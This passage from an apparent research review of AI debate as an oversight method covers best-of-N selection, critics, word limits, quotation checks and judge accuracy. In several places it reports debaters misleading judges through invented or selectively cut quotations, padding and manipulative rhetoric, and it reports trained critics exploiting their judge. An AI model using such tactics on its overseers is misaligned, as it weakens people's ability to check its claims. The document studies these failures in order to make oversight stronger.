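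| Claude 2.1 | 2 critiques (4) | Plain (1) | 54.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 critiques (18) | Plain (1) | 50.4% | 50.6% | 54.1% |
| Claude 2.1 | Best-of-4 (4) | 2 critiques (4) | 58.7% | 56.9% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Best-of-4 (4) | 16 critiques (18) | 56.6% | 55.7% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Best-of-8 (8) | Best-of-4 with 8 critiques (16) | 57.3% | 53.6% | 50.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | Best-of-8 (8) | Best-of-4 with 8 critiques (16) | 50.9% | 47.0% | 44.0% |

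Rewriting made Claude 2.1 somewhat more persuasive but did little for GPT-4-Turbo. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, best-of-4 beat rewriting for both debaters, at the same cost for Claude 2.1 and less than a quarter of the cost for GPT-4-Turbo.

Khan and colleagues also concluded that the combined method was less effective than best-of-N alone for the same number of model calls. No match compared best-of-16 directly with the 16-call combination using the same model, so this conclusion relies on each method's overall results. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, the GPT-4-Turbo debater finished second with best-of-16 and eighth with the combination, while the Claude 2.1 debater finished fourth and seventh.

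The advantage of best-of-N depends partly on the judge. GPT-4-Turbo was both a judge and the preference model, so best-of-N kept the arguments that this judge favored. The advantage was smaller or absent with the other two judges, and across all three, Claude 2.1 ranked slightly higher with the combination than with best-of-16. Khan and colleagues attributed the lower rankings of Claude's best-of-N versions to this mismatch in preferences. A developer who cannot match the preference model to the judge, for instance because the judge is a person, therefore has less reason to rule out rewriting.

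Independent drafts are hard to beat. As noted earlier, if draft quality is normally distributed, the best of 4 drafts averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 16 averages 1.77. Suppose the best of 4 is rewritten four times, and the rewrites center on its quality but vary half as much as independent drafts. The best rewrite would then average 1.03 + 0.5 × 1.03 = 1.55 standard deviations above the mean, before any benefit from the critique. The critique would have to add another 0.22 to match the best of 16.

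Khan and colleagues suggest they got these results because writing useful critiques is harder than identifying good arguments. This is plausible, but their experiment did not isolate the quality of the critiques. The preference model might have chosen the wrong critique, or the debater might have been unable to apply a good one within the word limit. Best-of-N also selected directly for winning the verdict, while the critique's score measured only whether it seemed helpful.

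Evidence from outside debate suggests that a critic doesn't have to be stronger than the writer to help. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40% of problems from two years of a mathematics competition wrote critiques for a model that solved 71.7%. After rewriting, the stronger model solved 75.0%, a gain of about two of the 60 problems. Critique quality also mattered. On another benchmark, when the stronger model had 16 attempts per question, rewriting after the worst critiques did slightly worse than not rewriting.

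### How rewriting goes wrong

Khan and colleagues had to fix several problems before they could use rewritten arguments.

| Problem | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Longer arguments | The debater adds every suggestion and ignores the word limit | Limit critiques to two points and 150 words, and reject arguments that are too long |
| Concessions | The debater with the wrong answer gives up after criticism it cannot address | Repeat the assigned answer, forbid concessions and let the debater ignore suggestions |
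| Mentions of the critique | The argument contains a phrase such as "The critique suggests" | Forbid such phrases and reject any rewrite containing the word "critique" |
| Misquotation | The critic recommends words that are not in the story | Require exact quotations and check them with a program |

Length made the early results hard to interpret. Rewritten arguments won more often than the originals, but they were also much longer, and model judges tend to favor long arguments. When Khan and colleagues allowed critiques of up to five points, debaters tried to include every point. Rewritten arguments tended to be longer even under the final limits, so length may explain some of their small advantage over plain ones.

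Concessions became more common because an accurate critic may ask the debater with the wrong answer for evidence that does not exist. One remedy was to tell the critic to suggest a strategic argument when no quotation supported the debater's side. This helps the wrong side make a better case, but without it, concessions would inflate the judge's measured accuracy.

Debaters' mentions of the critique can also inflate judge accuracy. Debaters assigned the wrong answer mentioned it more often, so judges could use these mentions, rather than the evidence, to identify the correct answer. Khan and colleagues told debaters not to mention the critique, but this was not enough, so they also filtered the output.

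Misquotation remained a problem, which they listed as an area for improvement. The preference model cannot see the story, so it may choose a critique because of an impressive quotation that the critic invented. If the debater copies the quotation, the program will mark it as unverified and the judge should distrust it, leaving the argument weaker. Running the same quotation check on each critique before scoring it would catch invented quotations with little extra compute.

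### Giving the critique to the judge

A critique can also help if the judge reads it, even when no one uses it to rewrite the argument. Elasky and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with a method they call proposer-critic debate. One model, the proposer, writes a solution, and a critic reads it and states whether it agrees. The two then argue for two rounds, both responding at the same time in each, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct.

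The critic has no assigned answer, so it can agree with the proposer, and both can be right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The judge sees the whole problem in both conditions, so the critic has no hidden text to quote and has to help by finding errors.

The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. Hidden tests determined whether a program was correct, and a puzzle solution had to match the target grid exactly.

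Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, because accuracy can make a careless judge look good. If 74 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 74%. Macro-F1 instead calculates one score for correct solutions and one for wrong solutions, then averages them. For verdicts with two possible labels, each score is:

F1 = 2h / (2h + e)

Here h is the number of solutions in that class that the judge labeled correctly, and e is the judge's total number of wrong verdicts. The judge that approves everything scores 148 / (148 + 26) = 0.85 on correct solutions and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

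The published error rates for one pair of models show how a gain in macro-F1 relates to a gain in accuracy. In every 100 verdicts without a critic, the judge approved about 70 correct solutions, rejected 10 wrong ones and made 19.5 errors. With a critic, it still approved about 70 correct solutions, but rejected nearly 18 wrong ones and made 12 errors. Macro-F1 rose by 14 points and accuracy by about 7, so the macro-F1 gains are not directly comparable with the accuracy gains in other experiments.

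### Results for five pairs of models

In the table below, the critic's lead is its macro-F1 minus the judge's when the judge sees only the problem and the solution. The leads are approximate because they come from rounded error rates. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict, first without a critic and then with one.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate in points (95% interval) | Critic's lead in points | Judge's checking |
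|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | +19 | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | +16 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | +12 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | −6 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | +1 | 67% → 53% |

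Debate clearly helped in three pairings. In the other two, the experiment would probably have detected a gain of more than 3 to 5 points, but it could have missed a smaller one.

Extra computation does not seem to explain the critic's benefit on code. For the two Qwen pairings, Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second proposer that defended its own solution. Compared with using a single proposer, adding the second made no significant difference for the larger judge and lowered the smaller judge's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

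The size of the gain also depended on the judge and its instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and find its own proof of any error. Removing these instructions and using a larger judge gave the following macro-F1 scores for the first Qwen pairing:

| Judge | Prompt | Without critic | With critic | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
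| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

The score with a critic barely changed, but the judge scored higher without one, so the gain shrank. About half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that had lowered the smaller judge's score when it worked without a critic. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 points the more robust estimate for this pairing, which puts the overall range at 7 to 16 points. However, the simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because the model more often returned verdicts that the program could not read.

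### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps when it classifies solutions better than the judge does alone and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three pairings that showed a gain, and neither held in the other two.

The larger models solved 60–74% of the problems themselves but correctly classified 76–91% of solutions. They were better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, including the two in which debate did not help, so this advantage alone was not enough to make a critic useful. The pairings in which debate helped differed from those two in the critic's lead over the judge.

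One programming problem shows a judge making good use of a critic. The task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes so that the sizes of its subtrees added up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted some totals that no tree can have. Without a critic, the judge tested the examples from the problem and one trivial case, then approved the program. When a critic pointed out that a tree with n nodes has a total of at least 2n − 1, the judge derived this minimum itself, tried a new three-node case, and found that the program failed.

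Another transcript shows a judge ignoring a correct objection. The program failed when the input was zero, and the critic identified that case but misstated what the program would print. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table in which the program handled zero with a special rule. The program had no such rule, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

The critic's claims need checking. Critics endorsed a wrong solution in 7–20% of cases. They rejected a correct one in less than 2% of puzzle cases but in 3–11% of code cases, often after incorrectly tracing what the program would do. It is hard to invent a convincing objection to a puzzle solution when the examples are visible, but a false account of how a program runs can seem convincing to a judge that does not run it.

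### How far five pairings can support a rule

The two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment cannot show whether both are necessary. Giving gpt-oss-20B a much stronger critic could test this. If debate still did not help, the judge's failure to check claims would be the likely cause.

General capability is another possible explanation, since debate helped the most capable pairs of models. The task may also matter, because debate helped in both puzzle pairings but in only one of the three code pairings. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describe the division as a capability threshold for the judge and report improvements on mathematics for the pairings above it.

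The critic's lead also explains less than it appears to. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after reading the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own. If the judge ends up about as accurate as the critic, its improvement will be about as large as the critic's lead. A developer could then get a similar result by using the critic's verdict without the judge. The judge is still needed if the critic might be dishonest, but these critics had not been trained to mislead.

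The evidence about checking is less certain than the scores. Only Claude Opus labeled the transcripts for whether the judge had done its own work, and no human verified the labels. The drop from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss-20B is probably too large to come from labeling errors, but the smaller differences could.

A related experiment also suggests that a judge's solo accuracy is not enough to predict whether debate will help. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and tested judges without giving them a prior belief. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not statistically significant. The two judges had almost the same solo accuracy, so they may have used the arguments differently. Carro and colleagues did not measure how the judges used the arguments, and they assigned the debaters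 their answers.

The rule needs to be tested on new pairings, especially because earlier results were mostly negative. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. In one of the failures, on a coding benchmark, judges who saw a debate approved 90% of the solutions labelled wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced the increase to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, and later found problems in 57% of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks.

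In the meantime, developers can check both conditions on a small set of labeled solutions from the intended task before using a critic. They can compare the critic's classifications with the judge's, then read some transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims.

### Leaving out the rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues also tested a shorter format in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening assessment. In the three successful pairings, removing all later speeches did not measurably change macro-F1, and the judge gave the same verdict on 94–99% of tasks. The first Qwen pairing scored 0.846 with the opening alone and 0.833 with the full debate.

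Rebuttals changed more verdicts for the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B. Across 988 tasks, they turned 104 of its rejections into approvals and 28 of its approvals into rejections. Its score did not improve, so the rebuttals made it more likely to agree with the proposer but no better at recognizing correct solutions.

The shorter format is much cheaper. The costs below are per task and exclude writing the original solution.

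| Proposer and judge | Proposer's defense only | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | $0.035 | $0.021 | $0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | $0.22 | $0.13 | $0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | $1.48 | $0.76 | $1.55 |

In all three pairings, one critique cost less than having the proposer defend itself at length, and it led to better verdicts.

Some debates still need a second round. In the simultaneous debates by Khan and colleagues, neither side can answer the other until then, and the decisive objection in the debate about Teena first appeared in that round. In proposer-critic debate, the critic's first message can contain an objection because the critic has already read the solution.

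Even so, Khan and colleagues found little benefit from longer debates when models judged. Accuracy was highest after one or two rounds. It remained high through six rounds with GPT-4-Turbo but fell considerably after the second round with GPT-3.5-Turbo. They kept three rounds so that each side could criticize its opponent and then respond to criticism.

Rebuttals might still be useful in training. A critic that never faces a reply could learn to make objections that sound convincing but are easy to refute. Elasky and colleagues measured only the verdicts of models they had not trained for debate, so their results do not show whether rebuttals would prevent this.

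## Limiting length and checking evidence

A method that seems to make debaters more persuasive may only be making their arguments longer. Khan and colleagues had this problem with rewriting. Researchers therefore need to control length before they compare methods.

### How much length matters

To measure the effect of length, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 each write arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words, and compared the six resulting debaters in a tournament on 291 questions. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates, and Elo ratings rose with word count.

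This doesn't prove that the judge was wrong to prefer longer arguments. A short paragraph with one quotation takes about 100 words, so a 300-word argument has room for more evidence. Soumik separated padding from content with two kinds of answer pairs. In one, the longer answer contained added filler. Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred the padded answer, scoring +0.44 and +0.40, where zero means no preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored +0.24, GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer, at −0.12.

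In the other kind of pair, the shorter answer was missing something, and all five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Verbosity bias, the preference for length regardless of content, therefore varies between models. Developers should test the judge they plan to use, preferably on debates, since Soumik used pairs of ordinary answers.

Length can also affect accuracy when both sides write the same amount. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One copy of a model explained the correct answer to a factual question, another defended a common misconception, and a third judged. Each side wrote once, with a limit between 30 and 300 words. Agarwal and Khanna weighted each wrong verdict by the judge's confidence:

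confidence-weighted error = (total confidence in wrong verdicts) / (total confidence in all verdicts)

For most models, this error was lowest at limits of 90 to 120 words. Above 120 words, it rose again for Mistral 7B but stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B. The test favored the wrong side, which was told to argue forcefully and emotionally while the correct side had to stay neutral. The results are therefore weak evidence for an ideal length in debates where both sides try to win.

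Khan and colleagues also had human judges read arguments of either 80–110 or 300–350 words. Human accuracy varied little across their trials with GPT-4 models, so length probably did not affect it much. Both debaters had the same word limits, so the trial could not show whether people favor the debater with the longer argument.

### Setting a word limit

Asking for a certain length is not enough, because models often miss it. Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than requested. Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100 words and rejected drafts with fewer than 70 or more than 150.

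If too few drafts passed, the program filled the gap with rejected ones and shortened any that were too long. When the cut fell inside a quotation, the program closed the quotation so it could still check the remaining words. It also added a marker to show that the argument was incomplete. This marker could make a judge trust the argument less, so researchers should count how often it appears.

The permitted range still allows one debater to write 210 words over three rounds and the other 450. GPT-4-Turbo usually stayed close to 100 words per argument, but other models varied more. Researchers can check whether length still has an effect by reporting average word counts alongside win rates.

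Giving debate and consultancy transcripts the same 900-word limit means debate can't win just because the judge reads more text. But the consultant then has 900 words to argue for its answer, while each debater has 450.

During training, a developer can penalize excess length. Kenton and colleagues set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, and reduced the reward in proportion to the excess. All three limits prevented the critic from winning through length. Kenton and colleagues warn that such limits may also stop a critic from explaining a real flaw clearly.

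### What a matching quotation proves

A length limit does not stop a debater from inventing evidence. Khan and colleagues verified quotations with a program that required an exact match except for capitalization and punctuation. The program checked only quotations that debaters put inside special tags, and the researchers instructed the judge not to trust text in ordinary quotation marks.

Matching a quotation to the story proves only that the words appear there in that order, not who said them, when, or whether the next sentence contradicts them. The isotope quotations in the debate about Teena, for example, were genuine but came from the wrong scene.

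Selective quotation can also reverse a sentence's meaning. If a story contains the sentence "Nobody believed the alien was real," a debater can quote "the alien was real" and pass the check. Because the program ignores punctuation, a debater could also present a character's question as a statement. A failed match does not prove dishonesty, since one wrong word is enough to make a quote fail.

In a separate test for invented quotations, Khan and colleagues counted a quotation as fake if it was more than seven words long and its word sequences had no similarity to the story. Weaker debaters used more fake quotations, while stronger ones used more verified quotations and longer ones. This difference may help explain why the stronger debaters won, but they were also more capable in other ways.

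Some correct answers are hard to support with any quotation, which contributed to 26% of the human judges' errors in debate. In 14% of errors, the correct answer required a large inference or a guess that went beyond the text. Khan and colleagues allowed each error to have several causes, so these categories can overlap.

### Quotations without arguments

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations helped by comparing versions of debate and consultancy in which the models could write only quotations, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo played every role, with best-of-16 for the debaters and consultants. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone.

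Without quotations, a debater with the wrong answer can invent a version of the story in which that answer is correct, and the judge can't check it. If only quotations are allowed, the debater has to find real passages, and the story usually contains more support for the correct answer. Letting debaters add their own arguments allows the one with the wrong answer to give a weak quotation a misleading interpretation. The debater with the correct answer can explain quotations too, but probably gains less because those quotations need less explanation.

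The result suggests that much of debate's benefit on this task comes from finding relevant passages. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because arguments make a debate more natural for people to read. Some objections also need explanation, such as the timing objection in the debate about Teena.

Khan and colleagues did not run this comparison with human judges, so people may also need the arguments more than GPT-4-Turbo did. However, 81% of the 16 human judges they surveyed said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding.

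### Testing whether the judge uses the evidence

Labels on quotations are useful only if the judge pays attention to them. Khan and colleagues tested this on 150 questions by altering finished transcripts. They removed the quotation tags from some transcripts, and in others they relabeled one side's verified quotations as unverified without changing the words.

With an early prompt, accuracy was about the same after every alteration, so the judge was ignoring the labels. A stricter prompt explained the labels in detail, told the judge to consider whether verified quotations supported each side, and reminded it just before the verdict not to trust unverified quotations. With this prompt, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were labeled unverified and low when the correct side's quotations were. The low accuracy was a good sign because the judge was responding to apparent evidence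 that the correct side had misquoted the story.

Developers can use the same approach to test whether a judge responds to other kinds of evidence:

| Change to the transcript | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Label one side's verified quotations as unverified | The judge becomes less confident in that side |
| Replace one side's quotations with real but irrelevant passages | The judge becomes less confident in that side |
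| Add filler to one side's arguments | The verdict stays the same |
| Exchange the two sides' positions | The verdict stays the same |

The second test matters because a judge could pass the first by counting labels. None of these tests requires an answer key. If a judge picks a side in 60 of 100 debates before the change and in 60 afterward, it may be ignoring the evidence. The developer should also compare individual verdicts, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.

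These tests complement reading the judge's explanations, which may be wrong about how it reached its verdict. Elasky and colleagues looked in the transcripts for signs that judges were checking a critic's claims. Changing a claim and seeing whether the verdict changes would show more directly whether the claim mattered.

### The number of rounds

More rounds give debaters more chances to present evidence and answer objections, but they also give the judge more to read. Two debaters writing 150 words per argument could produce 1,800 words over six rounds. The model judges in the experiments by Khan and colleagues did best after one or two rounds, and weaker judges lost accuracy after that.

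Khan and colleagues suggest that later rounds made the wrong side more persuasive. The correct debater often failed to find the best quotations, so extra rounds did not necessarily add better evidence. However, the preference model's scores for the correct side rose over the rounds, although these scores compared each argument only with a dummy reply.

In consultancy, accuracy rose with more rounds. The judge asked questions between rounds and became less likely to accept the consultant's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The advantage of debate over consultancy therefore depends partly on the number of rounds, and a result at three rounds may not hold at six.

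Human judges may benefit from longer debates. None of the 16 surveyed judges said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. The survey did not measure whether extra rounds would make judges more accurate.

Kenton and colleagues found that a model in training learned to exploit the judge sooner when they made the judge weaker, but that adding a speech in which the model replied to the critic compensated for this. Without that speech, the critic had the last word, so adding it may have helped more than adding a fourth or fifth round to a debate in which both sides have already answered each other.

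### Rhetorical style

An argument can stay within the word limit and use accurate evidence but still mislead through its style. Liu and colleagues tested this with their debates about detective stories. For each of four stories, they created one plain debate and 16 versions in which they rewrote one side's speeches, making 68 debates in total. They told the debaters not to invent facts, so checking quotations would probably not have exposed the manipulation.

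The table shows how far each style shifted the verdicts of the 369 participants toward the rewritten side.

| Style | Change to the speeches | Shift in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Adds another supporting reason and its facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Keeps returning to one early fact or interpretation | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Describes ordinary facts in technical or legal language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
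| Fallacies | Uses flawed reasoning, such as a false choice | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four combined | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the combined shift was statistically significant. Each style had about 75 participants, too few to measure its effect precisely or show which style worked best. The verbose speeches also contained an extra reason, so participants may have responded to that reason as well as to the length.

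The 8.6-point figure comes from comparing the two sets of rewritten debates with each other, not with the plain debates. Participants chose the first speaker's side 66.9% of the time when Liu and colleagues had rewritten that side and 49.7% of the time when they had rewritten the other, and 8.6 is half of that 17.2-point difference. In the plain debates, participants chose the first speaker's side 70.8% of the time. Compared with that result, rewriting seemed to help only the second speaker, but this may partly be due to chance because only 72 people judged the plain debates.

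Liu and colleagues also filtered the rewrites by having six models judge each debate. They kept a rewrite only if at least one model moved toward the rewritten side and none moved away. The human result therefore does not show how often such arguments would arise in ordinary debates.

Asking judges to watch for manipulation may not solve the problem. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the rewritten side, and 49% of those who read a plain debate also reported some bias. Participants who identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But they were not significantly more accurate, because the rewritten side was often correct.

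Paying attention to evidence looks more promising. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. This does not prove that telling judges to focus on physical evidence would help, since some debates may have contained clearer clues. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, logic and replies before deciding, but did not test this.

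### Why swapping cannot remove these effects

Liu and colleagues also found a position effect. Participants were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Swapping the order can balance out that effect, but not the effects of length and style, which stay the same whichever side speaks first.

Suppose the evidence favors the correct answer by 0.5 in log-odds, style favors the wrong answer by 0.8, and position bias favors whichever answer is in position A by 0.2. If the correct answer is in position A, the judge's log-odds for A are 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.1, so it picks B. After the swap, the log-odds for A are 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.5, so it picks A. The judge therefore picks the same wrong answer in both orders.

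To isolate the effect of style, a researcher has to exchange the styles while keeping the positions fixed, giving the persuasive style to the correct side in one version of the debate and to the wrong side in the other. If the style adds the same amount to either side's log-odds, averaging the two log-odds for the same answer cancels the effect, just as swapping positions cancels a constant position effect. This works only if the rewriting leaves the evidence unchanged, and the verbosity rewrites by Liu and colleagues changed it.

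## Whether the gains hold on other tasks and with trained debaters

Most of the evidence for voting, best-of-N and checked quotations comes from debates about a story the judge could not read, between models that were not trained to debate. An overseer will often face a different situation, where the judge may see the whole problem but be unable to solve it, and the debaters may have been trained to win. Either difference could remove the gains.

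### Hidden text and weaker reasoning

In the tests by Khan and colleagues, debaters could quote the story to give the judge facts it lacked. When the judge can already see the whole problem, debaters can only explain their reasoning, for example by pointing out that a solution to a word problem applies a discount twice. The judge then has to check that step with the same limited ability that kept it from solving the problem.

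Debate also has less room to improve accuracy when the judge can see the whole problem. A judge who hasn't read the story can only guess, so almost any relevant passage helps. But on mathematics problems the judge can see, they might get 85% right alone, so even a perfect debate could add only 15 percentage points, and a debater could talk them out of a correct answer with a misleading argument.

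GPQA is a set of very difficult science questions that come with experts' explanations of the answers. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on these questions in two ways. In one version, neither the judge nor the debaters saw the explanations. In the other, the debaters saw them and could quote them to the judge.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the judge could not see a text, which was a science-fiction story in one, a Wikipedia article in another and a GPQA explanation in the third. In five tasks, everyone saw the same text. These five covered academic subjects, common misconceptions, formal logic, grade-school mathematics and GPQA without the explanations. The ninth task combined college-level questions with images.

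Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides in three simultaneous rounds, and each argument was the best of four drafts. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy as a naive judge.

| Judge | Hidden text | Visible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
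| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Debate helped three of the four judges when the text was hidden from them, so the result from the science-fiction stories extends to other texts and models. All four judges did better still when they could read the text. When the judges could see the problem, only GPT-3.5 gained from debate, and the evidence for that gain is weak because its p-value of 0.037 comes from one of four comparisons. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, the difference was not significant.

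Debate did better than consultancy in every group of tasks, but Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline. A judge that can see the problem might do better by ignoring the consultant. The naive judge is a harder baseline to beat, and debate mostly failed to beat it on problems the judge could see.

The experiment could have missed a small benefit. At an accuracy of 75%, the standard error for 128 questions is 3.8 percentage points. Pooling the five visible-text tasks reduces it to 1.7 points. The difference between two independent pooled accuracies then has a standard error of 2.4 points, so a gain of less than about 5 points could look like chance.

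Kenton and colleagues found that best-of-4 made Gemini 1.5 Pro more persuasive but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. They called this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, since best-of-N is meant to approximate training. The result is weaker evidence against best-of-16, which selects more strongly. They also selected differently, by asking the debater model to compare the four drafts directly instead of using the judge model's probabilities.

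Reducing the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect either. On these tasks, the judges apparently gained little from seeing the debaters answer each other.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy on mathematics

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judges. They compared five debaters, using only opening arguments. Every debater was more persuasive when defending the correct answer. On hidden-text tasks, debaters with higher Elo ratings led to higher judge accuracy, though the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found. On visible problems, ratings and judge accuracy varied too little across debaters to show much of a trend.

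A later replication used a wider range of debaters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The researchers generated 100 wrong answers with worked solutions and paired each with a correct answer. Seven models debated, from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and four models judged: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the naive judge.

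This replication had only one round, so neither side could point out an error in the other's solution. Its Elo ratings may also have measured something besides skill, since the GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, and the Llama 2 7B judge with the Llama 2 13B debater. If a debater wins partly because its writing resembles the judge's own, its rating can rise without the judge becoming more accurate. The replication shows that the link between persuasiveness and accuracy can disappear, but it doesn't test debates in which each side criticizes the other.

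### Possible reasons for the weaker results

One possible reason is a poor match between judge and debaters. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself on problems it could see, the debaters had no advantage over it. Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the arguments. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the relevant judges, and only one of them gained from debate. Carro and colleagues later found that the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debates, which fits the idea that very weak judges do badly. But general ability may matter less than the gap between debaters and judge on the specific task, since Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic classified solutions better than the judge did.

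The judge may also receive a good argument but be unable to use it. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, picked the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 debates about formal logic, the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's case, so more persuasive drafts would probably not have helped. The 12 errors on common misconceptions had more varied causes. Six involved ambiguous questions, which neither a better judge nor a better debater could fully resolve.

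Kenton and colleagues also suggest that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions rather than to judge debates. If so, training judges on debates should help. The Claude 2 and Llama 3 experiments, discussed later, used trained judges, but those judges couldn't see the text being debated, so the results don't show whether training helps when the judge can see the whole problem.

People may be better than models at using a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half of the judges held mainstream views on the subject and half were skeptical. Two GPT-4o debaters argued for three rounds, and the judges could question them. Accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. In consultancy, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

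Consultants lowered judges' accuracy most when the judge began with the correct answer and the consultant defended the wrong one. In the 140 sessions of this kind, judges kept the correct answer only 49.3% of the time.

Judges could see the claims in full, but the debaters also had reference sources, so access to evidence may explain part of the gain. The 896 sessions came from the same 68 people, so the evidence is less precise than it would be from 896 independent sessions. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views, but only 4.7 points, which was not significant, for skeptics.

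### When the model chooses its answer

In most training, a model gives its own answer instead of defending an assigned one. To approximate this, Kenton and colleagues selected the debates and consultancies in which a model defended the answer it would have chosen. They call these open debate and open consultancy. The model chose correctly on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of visible-text questions and 71% of image questions.

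In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to accept a wrong choice as a correct one. In open debate, it accepted somewhat fewer correct choices but rejected many more wrong ones. Overall accuracy hides this difference. Suppose the model is right on 84 of 100 questions:

| Judge's behavior | Accuracy | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 84% | 0 of 16 |
| Accepts 71 of 84 correct answers and rejects 9 of 16 wrong ones | 80% | 9 of 16 |

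The first judge is more accurate, but only the second gives the model a useful training signal. A new test should therefore report how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it rejects wrong ones.

### Training debaters on hidden text

Four projects have gone beyond best-of-N and trained debaters against a model judge:

| Debater | Judge | Debate format | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
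| Claude 2 (2023) | Claude 2, trained alongside | One speech each | Judge accuracy did not clearly rise with debater skill |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | GPT-4-Turbo, trained beforehand | Two simultaneous rounds | Judge accuracy rose by 4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fixed | Solution and critique | Solutions improved and the judge stayed reliable for longer |
| Qwen3-30B (2026) | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B, fixed | Solution and critique, with or without two replies | Solutions improved, but the critic exploited the judge |

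The first two projects used the science-fiction questions. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Claude 2 to debate. Each side wrote one speech without seeing the other's, and its reward was the judge's log-odds in its favor. The researchers also trained the judge on the correct answers to 1,586 questions.

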